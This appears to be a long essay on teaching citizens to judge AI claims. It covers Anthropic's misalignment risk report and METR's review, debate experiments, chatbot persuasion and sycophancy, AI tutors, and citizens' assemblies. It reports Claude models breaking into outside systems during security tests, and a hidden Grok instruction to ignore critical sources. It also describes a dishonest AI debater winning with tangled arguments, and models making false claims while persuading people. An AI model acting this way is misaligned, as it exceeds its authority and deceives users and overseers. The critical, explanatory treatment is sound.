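Most people who understand the strongest models work for the companies that build them. They rank near the top of Anderson's scale of expertise, but they also have the most obvious conflict of interest, which is one of her warning signs. Most climate scientists have no comparable financial stake in their subject. A student who rules out every AI expert with a financial stake will find few left who have seen the evidence, but accepting them all would in effect let the companies judge themselves.

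Her signs of unresponsiveness also apply to too many people. Announcing results to the press before other experts have reviewed them ought to count against a scientist, but in AI nearly everyone does this. Companies also have a respectable reason to withhold data, since publishing it could help competitors or criminals, but an outsider can't easily tell when that is the real reason.

Forecasters have short track records on advanced AI, and for some predictions no useful record can exist. A prediction that a model will not cause a catastrophe looks right until a catastrophe happens, so a careless forecaster and a careful one may both have perfect records for years. Students do better to check smaller claims that turn out right or wrong within months, such as a company's statement that it has found all incidents of a certain kind.

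Finally, specialists disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, as the long-term forecasts showed. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms, and Hardwig thought that anyone who couldn't suspend judgement would have to choose on some nonrational basis. Voters who suspend judgement are still choosing a policy, because leaving the law as it is has consequences too. But they can look for narrower points on which the two sides agree.

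### Anthropic, METR and a risk rated "low"

In August 2026, the developer Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models as of mid-July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating because of recent security incidents involving its models.

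Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

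A lay reader can't assess most of Anthropic's arguments, such as the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. But the reader can see that METR accepted the conclusion, though not most of the arguments for it. Similarly, an engineer might call a bridge safe because its steel is sound, while an inspector calls it safe so far because no lorries have crossed it. They agree about the bridge today, but would give different answers about whether it will be safe next year.

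METR's agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if METR had investigated for itself. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not have caught a problem that Anthropic had failed to write down. Their review still adds something, because they reached the same rating for a different reason and said where the argument was weak. Anthropic also had its model Claude review the risk assessment. Even a very favorable review from Claude should barely change the reader's confidence, because relying on it would involve epistemic circularity, or using a source to establish that the same source is reliable.

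*Credentials* are of little help in judging evaluators of AI models, because nobody licenses these evaluators the way states license doctors. Readers can find out that METR has tested models for several developers, which is relevant experience, but they can't find out whether its tests are good.

The reader can learn more about *interests*. Anthropic gains if people believe that its models are safe, and it had the right to veto or redact METR's review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In the newsletter *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that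 METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

These objections are serious, but they bear on different questions. METR has no authority to stop Anthropic from doing anything, which is a good reason to want a regulator but doesn't make METR's testimony false. The social ties do weaken that testimony. Friends tend to be too kind, and that is a reason to discount METR's agreement somewhat, but not its criticisms.

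METR's track record supports this reading. When Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk from models automating research was very low, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. A reviewer's agreement is stronger evidence when the reviewer sometimes disagrees in public, as the example of the 100 imaginary models illustrates.

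Anthropic's recent disclosures count in favour of its honesty but against its ability to find problems. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It later admitted in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search had missed a fourth. Staff found the missing transcripts while gathering material to share with METR, so the outside reviewer was useful before it had written anything. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, though Claude did much of the checking. Anthropic had made a checkable claim that turned out to be incomplete, and it corrected the claim within six weeks without a reporter forcing it to.

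| Statement | What a careful lay reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| The models of July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment | Probably true, since a reviewer who has disagreed before found the support weak and still agreed |
| Anthropic's training and safeguards are what kept the risk low | Not established |
| Anthropic's monitoring would catch a dangerous model | Doubtful, and the withheld examples make it more so |
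| The risk from the next model will also be low | Doesn't follow, because METR's main reason was limited capability |

The last row matters most to a voter. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, each improvement in its abilities makes it less safe, and a rating from July is weak evidence of safety in December. A voter could understand this without knowing how anyone tests for misalignment, and could then ask a legislator who will repeat the review for each new model and whether those reviewers will see what the public can't.

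Withheld evidence remains a problem. In November, METR reported on a separate matter, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason if true, but readers can't check it. However, METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Students should learn to look for such a statement in any review, because without one they can't tell whether evidence is missing.

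### Leaving the page

Someone who read only Anthropic's 186 pages, however carefully, would have missed nearly everything in this analysis that came from METR and Gyges. Readers find such things by making a habit of lateral reading, which means leaving a source and judging it by what others have written about it.

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford named the habit after watching 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students judge websites. In one task, participants compared the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. The students mostly stayed on the two sites, studied the layout and the "about" page, and tended to prefer the splinter group. The fact-checkers opened new tabs within seconds and soon found out who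 was behind each site.

Schools can teach this. In a later study by Wineburg and colleagues, high school students in government classes in one American school district improved more after six 50-minute lessons than students who had their usual lessons. Results for adults are less encouraging. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. Some learned lateral reading, to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and others learned to search for evidence about a particular claim. Both groups became slightly better at telling good information from bad, although not every gain was statistically significant. Two weeks later all the groups had improved, including the control group, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between them.

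The lesson seems to work but need repeating. People searched more after the training. Lateral reading lowered their trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims raised their trust in good ones, so a course should include both. The training also didn't backfire, which was a real possibility because Kevin Aslett and colleagues had reported in 2023 that people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them, especially when the search turned up poor sources.

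A Stanford team led by Jeffrey Hancock tested a much cheaper approach with older Americans. Stanford Impact Labs' *Can Digital Literacy Interventions Build AI Know-how?* describes 15- and 45-second videos that taught lateral reading, "reading upstream" (following links back to the original source) and searching for an image's source. In small experiments, about a quarter of people aged 55 and over later used these techniques frequently. The team then ran the videos as YouTube advertisements, which reached more than 10 million viewers. In field studies, the videos improved digital literacy for $0.22 a person.

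That price is remarkable, but a student who has just learned Goldman's tests should notice who is reporting it. Stanford Impact Labs funded the work, and one of the project's partners, Jigsaw, belongs to Google, which also owns YouTube. Three-quarters of the older adults in the experiments did not become frequent users of the tools. The team's tests of its materials with other communities may be more useful to planners. People who came through free workshops advertised by the writers' organisation PEN America gained more than people recruited by an online survey company. The workshop attendees may have been keener to learn, or they may have learned more because they trusted the messenger.

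The Anthropic case shows why reading upstream belongs in the same lesson. SiliconANGLE's account of the risk report gives the correct change of rating, from "very low" to "low", but attaches it to "Threat Model 2", while the report's own contents list puts misalignment under threat model 1. A student who followed the news story's label would open the wrong chapter. Checking it takes two minutes, and the mistake is a harmless one on which to practise. (Whether a chatbot can do this checking for people is a question for later.)

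### When two better-informed sides argue

Lateral reading often leads to two knowledgeable people who contradict each other. Juries regularly face this problem, and Goldman thought that a novice could learn something from watching such experts argue. AI researchers have tested the idea as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two such systems debate each other, in the hope that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

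Early experiments were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people difficult questions about a text too long to read properly in the time they had, along with written arguments for two competing answers. The arguments didn't help them choose the right answer, and adding a round of replies made no difference.

Akbir Khan and colleagues had much better results in 2024. They used questions about short stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a language model could read the story, and each had to argue for a different answer over several rounds. The judge couldn't read the story but saw the debaters' quotations from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

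| Judge | Correct without help | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker language models | 48% | 76% |

Debate also worked better than advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. When the researchers selected more persuasive debaters, judges got more answers right, perhaps because a skilled debater can find more support for a true answer. The models in this experiment are now far out of date, but its design still matters. Every question had an answer that somebody could look up, and judges could rely on the genuine quotations from either side.

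In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI advisers or a conversation with one. Judges were about 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a conversation. The gain was about 15 points among people whose views already matched mainstream science, but sceptics who started out wrong moved only about 5 points towards the right answer.

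Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, also in 2025, found no general benefit from simple ways of helping people catch a model's mistakes. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Showing them arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched a question online became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. After reanalysing earlier experiments with more hopeful results, Recchia and colleagues concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

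Beth Barnes, who co-wrote METR's October review, had found a different problem while working on debate at OpenAI. In 2020 she described how a dishonest debater could make an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent would know it was wrong but be unable to find the mistake. The judge then sees a detailed case from one side and only a general objection from the other, so the dishonest side wins by Goldman's test of who answers whom.

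These experiments suggest that non-experts can judge an argument between experts fairly well if they can check some of what each side says, and much less well if they can't. Khan's judges had the marked quotations, but a citizen comparing Anthropic with METR has nothing equivalent for the withheld examples. A regulator could provide a similar check by reading the confidential documents and certifying, without publishing them, that each side had described them accurately. That would take far less expertise than judging the risk itself.

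Teachers can run Khan's experiment without any AI. Two students read a short story and argue for different answers to a question about it, while the rest of the class, who haven't read it, write down how likely they think each answer is. The teacher confirms which quotations are real in one round but not in the next. Students calculate their Brier scores for both rounds and then read the story. Most will have believed a false answer at least once, and can go back through the debate to find where it convinced them.

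## Using AI to teach citizens about AI

Many students who want to check a claim about AI will ask a chatbot. It answers within seconds at any hour, and it will explain the same point in ten ways, which few teachers have time to do. But students who learn about AI this way rely on the technology they are supposed to judge, and the company that built it has a stake in what they conclude.

### The circularity argument

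Set out in steps, the worry is this:

1. Citizens need to judge how far they can trust AI systems and the companies that build them.
2. Most people can't check the relevant facts themselves, so they depend on a teacher.
3. Suppose that the teacher is an AI system.
4. If the system is wrong or biased about AI, its lessons will be too.
5. Students who know about AI only from those lessons have nothing to compare them with, so they won't notice.
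6. Their trust in AI after the lessons is therefore no evidence that AI deserves it, and people in that position can't oversee it.

Step 5 is the weak step because hardly anyone learns about AI only from AI. Students also have newspapers, parents and classmates, and one outside source may be enough to expose a mistake. The argument gets stronger as those sources come to depend on AI too. If a teacher prepares lessons with the same chatbot that students use at home, the students appear to have two independent sources but have only one.

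The argument also combines four problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Problem | Example | Would a rival company's model help? |
|---|---|---|
| A source vouches for itself | A student asks a chatbot whether its answers are reliable | Yes, if the rival has different faults |
| The maker has a conflict of interest | The student asks whether the law should make AI companies liable for harm | Only partly, since all the companies may dislike the same law |
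| Models share errors | Two chatbots give the same outdated voting deadline | No |
| People lose unaided skill | The student can no longer judge a source without help | No |

### When a circle is harmless

People already rely on sources they can't verify independently. In "Epistemic Circularity" (1986), the philosopher William Alston pointed out that nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them. For example, someone who checks one thermometer against another still has to look at both.

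Alston thought a circular argument could justify its conclusion if the source really was reliable, and he didn't conclude that people should distrust their eyes. But such an argument can't be used to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. For example, a fortune-teller could ask a crystal ball whether its past predictions had come true, and it might report a perfect record.

The senses do offer something better, as Alston argued in later work. People use them to make predictions that could fail but mostly don't, and they can compare what they see with what others see. A straight stick looks bent in water but feels straight, which is how people learn when not to trust their eyes.

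Students can't check most of what they read in a textbook or a chatbot's answers, and both come from companies with a product to sell. But mistakes in a textbook are easier to expose, because every student gets the same words and a parent or rival publisher who finds a mistake can show it to everyone. A chatbot gives each student a different answer in private, and its maker can change the model overnight.

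The circularity of using AI to teach people about AI does little harm if something other than the AI would reveal a mistake before much depended on the answer. A student can check a chatbot's explanation of Bayes' rule by counting sessions, but has no such check on what it says about whether its own safeguards work. Readers of Anthropic's risk report also lack such a check when Anthropic has Claude review it.

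### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Companies' interests can affect their models' answers. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and removed it. Users found the instruction because Grok displayed it when asked. A bias that came from training would have been much harder to find.

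A chatbot can also mislead people when nobody has tampered with it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Of the eight strategies they gave the models, concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The number of checkable claims a model made predicted its persuasiveness better than anything else in the study.

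Conversations with more claims also contained more false ones. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That leaves nine or ten false claims per conversation, and a student who spent two minutes checking each of the 25 claims would need 50 minutes to find them. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

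This is awkward for civic education, which teaches people to ask for facts. Students also need to know that a long list of facts they haven't checked is not much better than a short one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. A school could apply a similar length limit by capping its AI tutor's replies at 50 words. Students would then have a chance to question each claim, although the tutor might still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

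In both projects, the researchers had told the models to persuade people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied ordinary discussion instead. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Most participants discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefings, discuss them in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same survey again.

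Across 65 proposals, the chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as deliberation had. But unlike the deliberative polls, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be too ready to tell people what they want to hear, though they didn't test this.

These results are mildly reassuring about taxes and energy, but less so about AI. Half of the 12 topics concern chatbots, including whether a chatbot may use someone's past conversations without telling that person, but none concerns whether governments should license AI companies or make them liable for harm. The standard of comparison for the chatbot topics is a forum that Meta, which made one of the six models, ran with Stanford in 2023.

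Hewitt and colleagues say it would be especially concerning if a model's answers departed from the results of deliberation in a way that benefited its maker. A newspaper could check for this in models' answers about the MONITOR Act, but only after someone had held a deliberative poll on the bill.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

A student who doubts one model's answer may ask another model. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, both are right on 810 and both are wrong on 10, so they agree on 820. About 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

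If the models tend to fail on the same questions, their agreement means less. Let e be each model's error rate and r the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together. Then

P(both wrong) = e² + r × e × (1 − e)

P(both right) = (1 − e)² + r × e × (1 − e)

P(wrong, given that they agree) = P(both wrong) ÷ [P(both wrong) + P(both right)]

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 questions with e at 10%.

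| Correlation | Both wrong | Both right | They disagree | Share wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 810 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 837 | 126 | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 864 | 72 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% |

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second model exposes only 36 of the first one's 100 mistakes, instead of the 90 it would expose if their errors were independent. Asking the second model is still worthwhile, because when the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong and the student knows to check another source.

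Real models do share errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on questions with four options, they would have matched a third of the time. This isn't a correlation of 0.6, because it doesn't account for how often both models were wrong, so the 0.6 in the table is only an illustration. Worryingly, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend that year, and also that models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves. If a school has one model mark another's lessons, the marks are therefore likely to be generous.

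Errors on practical facts may overlap less. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots before the November midterms, using questions people commonly type into Google. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. With such large differences, checking a second chatbot would often have revealed a problem, though asking the local election office would have been better.

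*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit behind the test, said it got similar results on the ordinary website. The nonprofit may be partisan, since it tested attack lines against Democratic candidates only. That would matter for its findings about candidates, but should matter less for findings about registration deadlines, which are the same for both parties.

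Students can also bias a second opinion by telling the model what they already think. In *The Hidden Cost Of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene had 60 people rank items for a survival exercise, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, because the assistant tended to repeat their errors. Training in how to write prompts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A student who wants a second opinion should therefore start a new conversation and leave out both their own answer and the first model's.

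### What people can do once the AI is gone

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to spot fake news by discussing it with a chatbot. The 67 participants completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with the chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

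| What the researchers compared | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same items before and after the discussion | Up 21.3 points |
| Unaided judgements at the start of the session, week 0 to week 4 | Down 6.8 points, which could be chance |
| Unaided judgements just after using the chatbot, week 0 to week 4 | Down 15.3 points |

The paper's summary gives the first and last of these figures as percentages, but they are percentage points. A fall from 80% to 65%, for example, is 15 points but 19% of the original score.

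The largest fall is the difference between two tests that both came straight after a session with the chatbot. It therefore also doesn't show how much worse people were than before the study, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it that way. The unaided judgements at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, and they fell by much less. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the falls could also be due to boredom or harder items. The chatbot was also more reliable than one would be at home, because the researchers had removed the six items it got wrong.

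After a month of correct answers, people had apparently learned no lasting skill, but it is less clear that the chatbot made them worse. About a quarter of them came to believe it was teaching them.

A larger experiment shows more clearly how AI can interfere with learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practice mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot designed to give hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had practiced without AI. The hint version raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did only about as well on the exam as those who had practiced without it.

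Rani and colleagues found that when the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the discussion but better alone afterwards. They looked at about 20 conversational strategies, so this could be a coincidence, but it fits the Turkish result.

Citizens need to be able to judge for themselves whether to trust answers from their phones. People often hand other skills over to machines without regretting it, as most have with long division, and similarly a citizen who always carries a phone may not need to recognise a fake photograph without one.

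### The case for AI tutors

In the right conditions, AI can teach well. In a study published in 2025, Greg Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a well-run class with group work. Students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor took them one step at a time through solutions the instructors had written. These were strong students, and they took the test straight after the lesson.

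Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2025 that British adults who researched political issues with a chatbot gained as much accurate knowledge as those who searched the internet themselves. Someone who wouldn't have searched at all might therefore learn a lot from asking a chatbot.

The wider evidence is mixed. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford searched a collection of 1,686 papers and found 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce their work, but neither use helped consistently. In one study, American high school students who used an interactive AI tool did better than those with a digital textbook, immediately and several days later. Several other studies found no benefit over ordinary materials.

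One of the studies on producing work compared how students on an American mathematics platform handled text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, and problems with graphs. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practicing the text problems than the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems on supervised tests.

Most of the recent studies took place in colleges, often in science or computing, and none shows whether gains last. More confident summaries of the research deserve suspicion. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that all 39 papers combining results on AI in education were positive, but an audit of 14 of them found serious flaws in every one. One of the underlying studies compared nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI to students who had no study sessions.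 The 39 reviews draw on the same selected studies, so each adds little to the others.

Students also have to use the tutor. Education Week (2026) cites a study in which 40 to 47% of students never opened an AI tutoring platform when left to work alone. This may be why AI has had its best tutoring results with people in charge, according to the National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring*. In a trial reported in 2024, Rose Wang and colleagues gave human tutors an AI assistant that suggested what to say next. The tutors' students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and students of the lowest-rated tutors were 9 points more likely.

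This evidence supports having students in a course on overseeing AI use AI to practise skills whose results somebody can check. A chatbot could set new base-rate problems, explain a difficult paragraph of a system card, or play a legislator who keeps avoiding the question. It shouldn't decide what students learn about the company that made it.

### Company money and school bans

Teachers need training too, and AI companies have offered to pay for it. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aimed to train 400,000 teachers over five years, or about one in ten in the United States. That is less than $60 per teacher, which won't buy much training, but the funding could still influence which AI products teachers think of first.

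The case for taking the money is that teachers need help now and few districts can pay for it. The union, which runs the academy, also has its own reasons to resist software that might replace its members. But in Goldman's drug studies, research that drug companies had paid for rarely reached unfavourable conclusions, which is a reason for caution here. Trainers could please a sponsor without saying anything false, for example by spending five sessions on writing better prompts and none on when to refuse a product. Before accepting such training, a district should ask whether the sponsors see the materials in advance, whether the course covers incidents involving their models, and whether teachers may publish criticism of it.

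The two largest American school districts have chosen to restrict AI instead. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students. These policies protect the practice students do in class, which the Turkish experiment suggests is worth protecting. They can do much less about students' use of AI at home. MIT News cites a Pew finding that one in five American teenagers regularly get news from chatbots, and a ban at school could leave them to do so without guidance.

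A ban also doesn't stop teachers from getting their lesson plans from a chatbot. The ban does little harm to civic education, since students can complete the six-lesson unit without AI. New York's choice to restrict younger students more than older ones seems sensible, because high school students will soon vote and should see, with a teacher present, how a model responds to questions about its maker.

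### Breaking the circle

People who take no money from AI developers should write the core of the course, the parts about whom to trust and why. These include who may inspect a model, what tests can miss, and which incidents companies were slow to disclose. A chatbot may explain this material but shouldn't supply it. The writers will probably use AI in their research, so they should check every fact against an original document and list those documents for teachers.

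Outside auditors can then test the tutor, much as the nonprofit tested chatbots on voting. To check for a conflict of interest, they could ask it 20 questions about its maker and the same 20 about a rival company. One question might be whether the company's models have ever broken into another organisation's systems. If the answers about the maker leave out more, the school has a reason to choose another tutor or use this one only for mathematics. The auditors would have to repeat the test whenever the maker changed the model.

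Schools should judge AI lessons by what students can do without AI a month or two later, compared with a class that learned without it. Scores from practice sessions would have made the ordinary chatbot in Turkey look like a success. (Trials of AI literacy lessons raise further problems of measurement.)

Students can do some of the checking themselves, using questions with known answers. In a class of 25, each student could write 20 yes-or-no questions about public facts, such as whether a bill has passed the House or whether a county allows voting on Sundays, and look up the answers in official records. They then put each question to two models in separate conversations. If each model gets 10% of the 500 questions wrong, the class will have about 50 mistakes from each, enough for a rough estimate of how often both models get the same question wrong. Students can then redo the table for second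 opinions with their own numbers.

A good score would show only that a model is reliable on similar questions. A model that never gets a polling date wrong could still give slanted answers about whether its maker should be liable for harm, and the class couldn't check those answers against an official record. The class should also ask some of its questions in other languages. When Gardner's researchers asked chatbots the same voting questions in English and Spanish, the chatbots left 14% of the English questions and 32% of the Spanish ones unanswered.

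## Giving citizens real decisions to practise on

Students who check a chatbot against official records learn to judge claims, but they don't get to decide anything. Dewey thought people learned democracy by practising it, and most adults get little practice at choosing between AI policies or at checking what officials do afterwards. A citizens' assembly offers some of that practice. Its members, drawn by lottery, study a question, deliberate and send recommendations to officials, who should then reply. Several governments, universities and companies have tried assemblies or similar exercises on AI. The members have generally worked hard and produced sensible proposals, but it is less clear what they learned, and officials have rarely been required to reply.

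### From 7,000 letters to 40 seats

In November 2025, a citizens' assembly on AI met for two weekends at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 answered a questionnaire about AI, 177 of those said they were willing to give up four days, and the organisers selected 40 members.

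A simple lottery among the volunteers would probably have produced an unbalanced group, because people who volunteer for four days of discussion about AI differ from their neighbours. The organisers therefore set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and weighted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group closer to all the targets. When somebody declined, they drew a replacement the same way.

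| | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Place themselves at 8 to 10 on a political scale where 10 is far right | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The mix of education levels changed the most. About 87 volunteers had a tertiary education and 90 didn't, and the organisers seated 15 of the former and 25 of the latter, so a volunteer's chance of getting a seat was about 17% with a tertiary education and 28% without. The correction for politics was weaker. Only 3 of the 37 members who gave a political position were well to the right, and one more would have raised that share from 8% to 11%.

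Weighting can correct only for traits that the organisers have measured, and only among people who volunteer. Nine in ten people who received a letter never answered. The organisers suspect that some didn't reply because they felt they didn't know enough about AI. If so, the assembly had already lost many of the people who most needed it before the draw began. The members also voted regularly, so they were already more active citizens than most.

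Practical help may do more than better weighting to bring in reluctant people. A Belgian panel on AI in 2024 offered professional childcare, hotel rooms for people who lived far away, and a place for a companion. All 60 people it selected came to the first meeting, and only three dropped out later.

Forty people is also a small sample. If 60% of the public would support a new AI agency after studying the question, roughly one in eight perfectly random groups of 40 would still tie or vote against it. Officials can reduce this risk by holding several assemblies on the same question or by acting only on large majorities. Seating more volunteers would not make up for the people who never replied, since 4,000 volunteers can be as unrepresentative as 40.

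### Four days in Lausanne

On the first day, members agreed on rules for discussion and heard Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explain how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the Swiss parliament then discussed regulation and how far Switzerland should depend on foreign technology. On the second day, members questioned experts, including Salathé, and sorted their own concerns into eight groups.

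Two weeks later they reduced the eight groups to five issues and wrote objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals in small groups, debated them together, voted, and corrected the wording on a large screen. They did all this without using AI.

The members asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also suggested that citizens' assemblies could help monitor how the government carries out its AI strategy. These ideas are reasonable but much vaguer than the bills before the US Congress. The proposal for an audit body, for example, doesn't specify which documents auditors could demand or whether they could stop a release. The members had spent much of their time choosing what to discuss. An assembly that began with a narrower question, such as whether developers should need approval before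 releasing a model, could have spent all four days answering it.

Critics of assemblies often object that whoever picks the experts can steer the result. In Lausanne, the organiser's own professor gave the main introduction to AI, which covered Swiss AI projects. One of the assembly's proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. This doesn't prove that he steered anyone. Before the assembly, 57% of people who answered the questionnaire already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while only 10% trusted technology companies. Members also gave the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but a high rating is weak evidence of balance because people who depend on a speaker for facts can't easily tell what the speaker left out. Organisers could let members choose some of the experts and give a critic time to respond to the main speaker.

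The official response is the weakest part of the Swiss example. The EPFL AI Center planned to publicise the proposals and explore how they might inform later debates, but its final report doesn't mention any public authority that had agreed to respond to the proposals. So although members practised choosing between policies, they had no chance to check what happened afterwards.

### Why Belgian members came to trust AI

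The Belgian panel met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April 2024, when Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU. Its organisers left out how AI works because they thought that technical details would soon be out of date and that members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". Experts did answer the question "What is AI?", but only after members had watched demonstrations of 15 applications in fields such as health, defence and the media.

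The members seem to have wanted more. Their final text, in the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, says people need to understand how AI works, including where its data comes from and how developers train it.

Members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, while worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell further, from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers saw these changes as confirming that citizens' panels transform people's attitudes. Members may have feared something unfamiliar and then learned that it was more useful and less mysterious than they had thought.

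But the demonstrations may also have won the members over. Presenters normally demonstrate what works, and 15 successes reveal little about how often a system fails. The change in views about employment is especially hard to explain as learning. Members became much less worried about jobs, even though their own text cites an estimate that 7% of jobs will disappear and lists higher unemployment among the risks.

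A good course should make people trust reliable systems more and unreliable ones less, so higher trust alone isn't a sign of success. To test whether a panel does this, organisers could randomly assign 240 volunteers to four groups of 60.

| Group | What members get | What the group helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | The questionnaires | How much opinions change without any event |
| Discussion | Speakers and small-group discussion | The effect of the speakers and the discussion |
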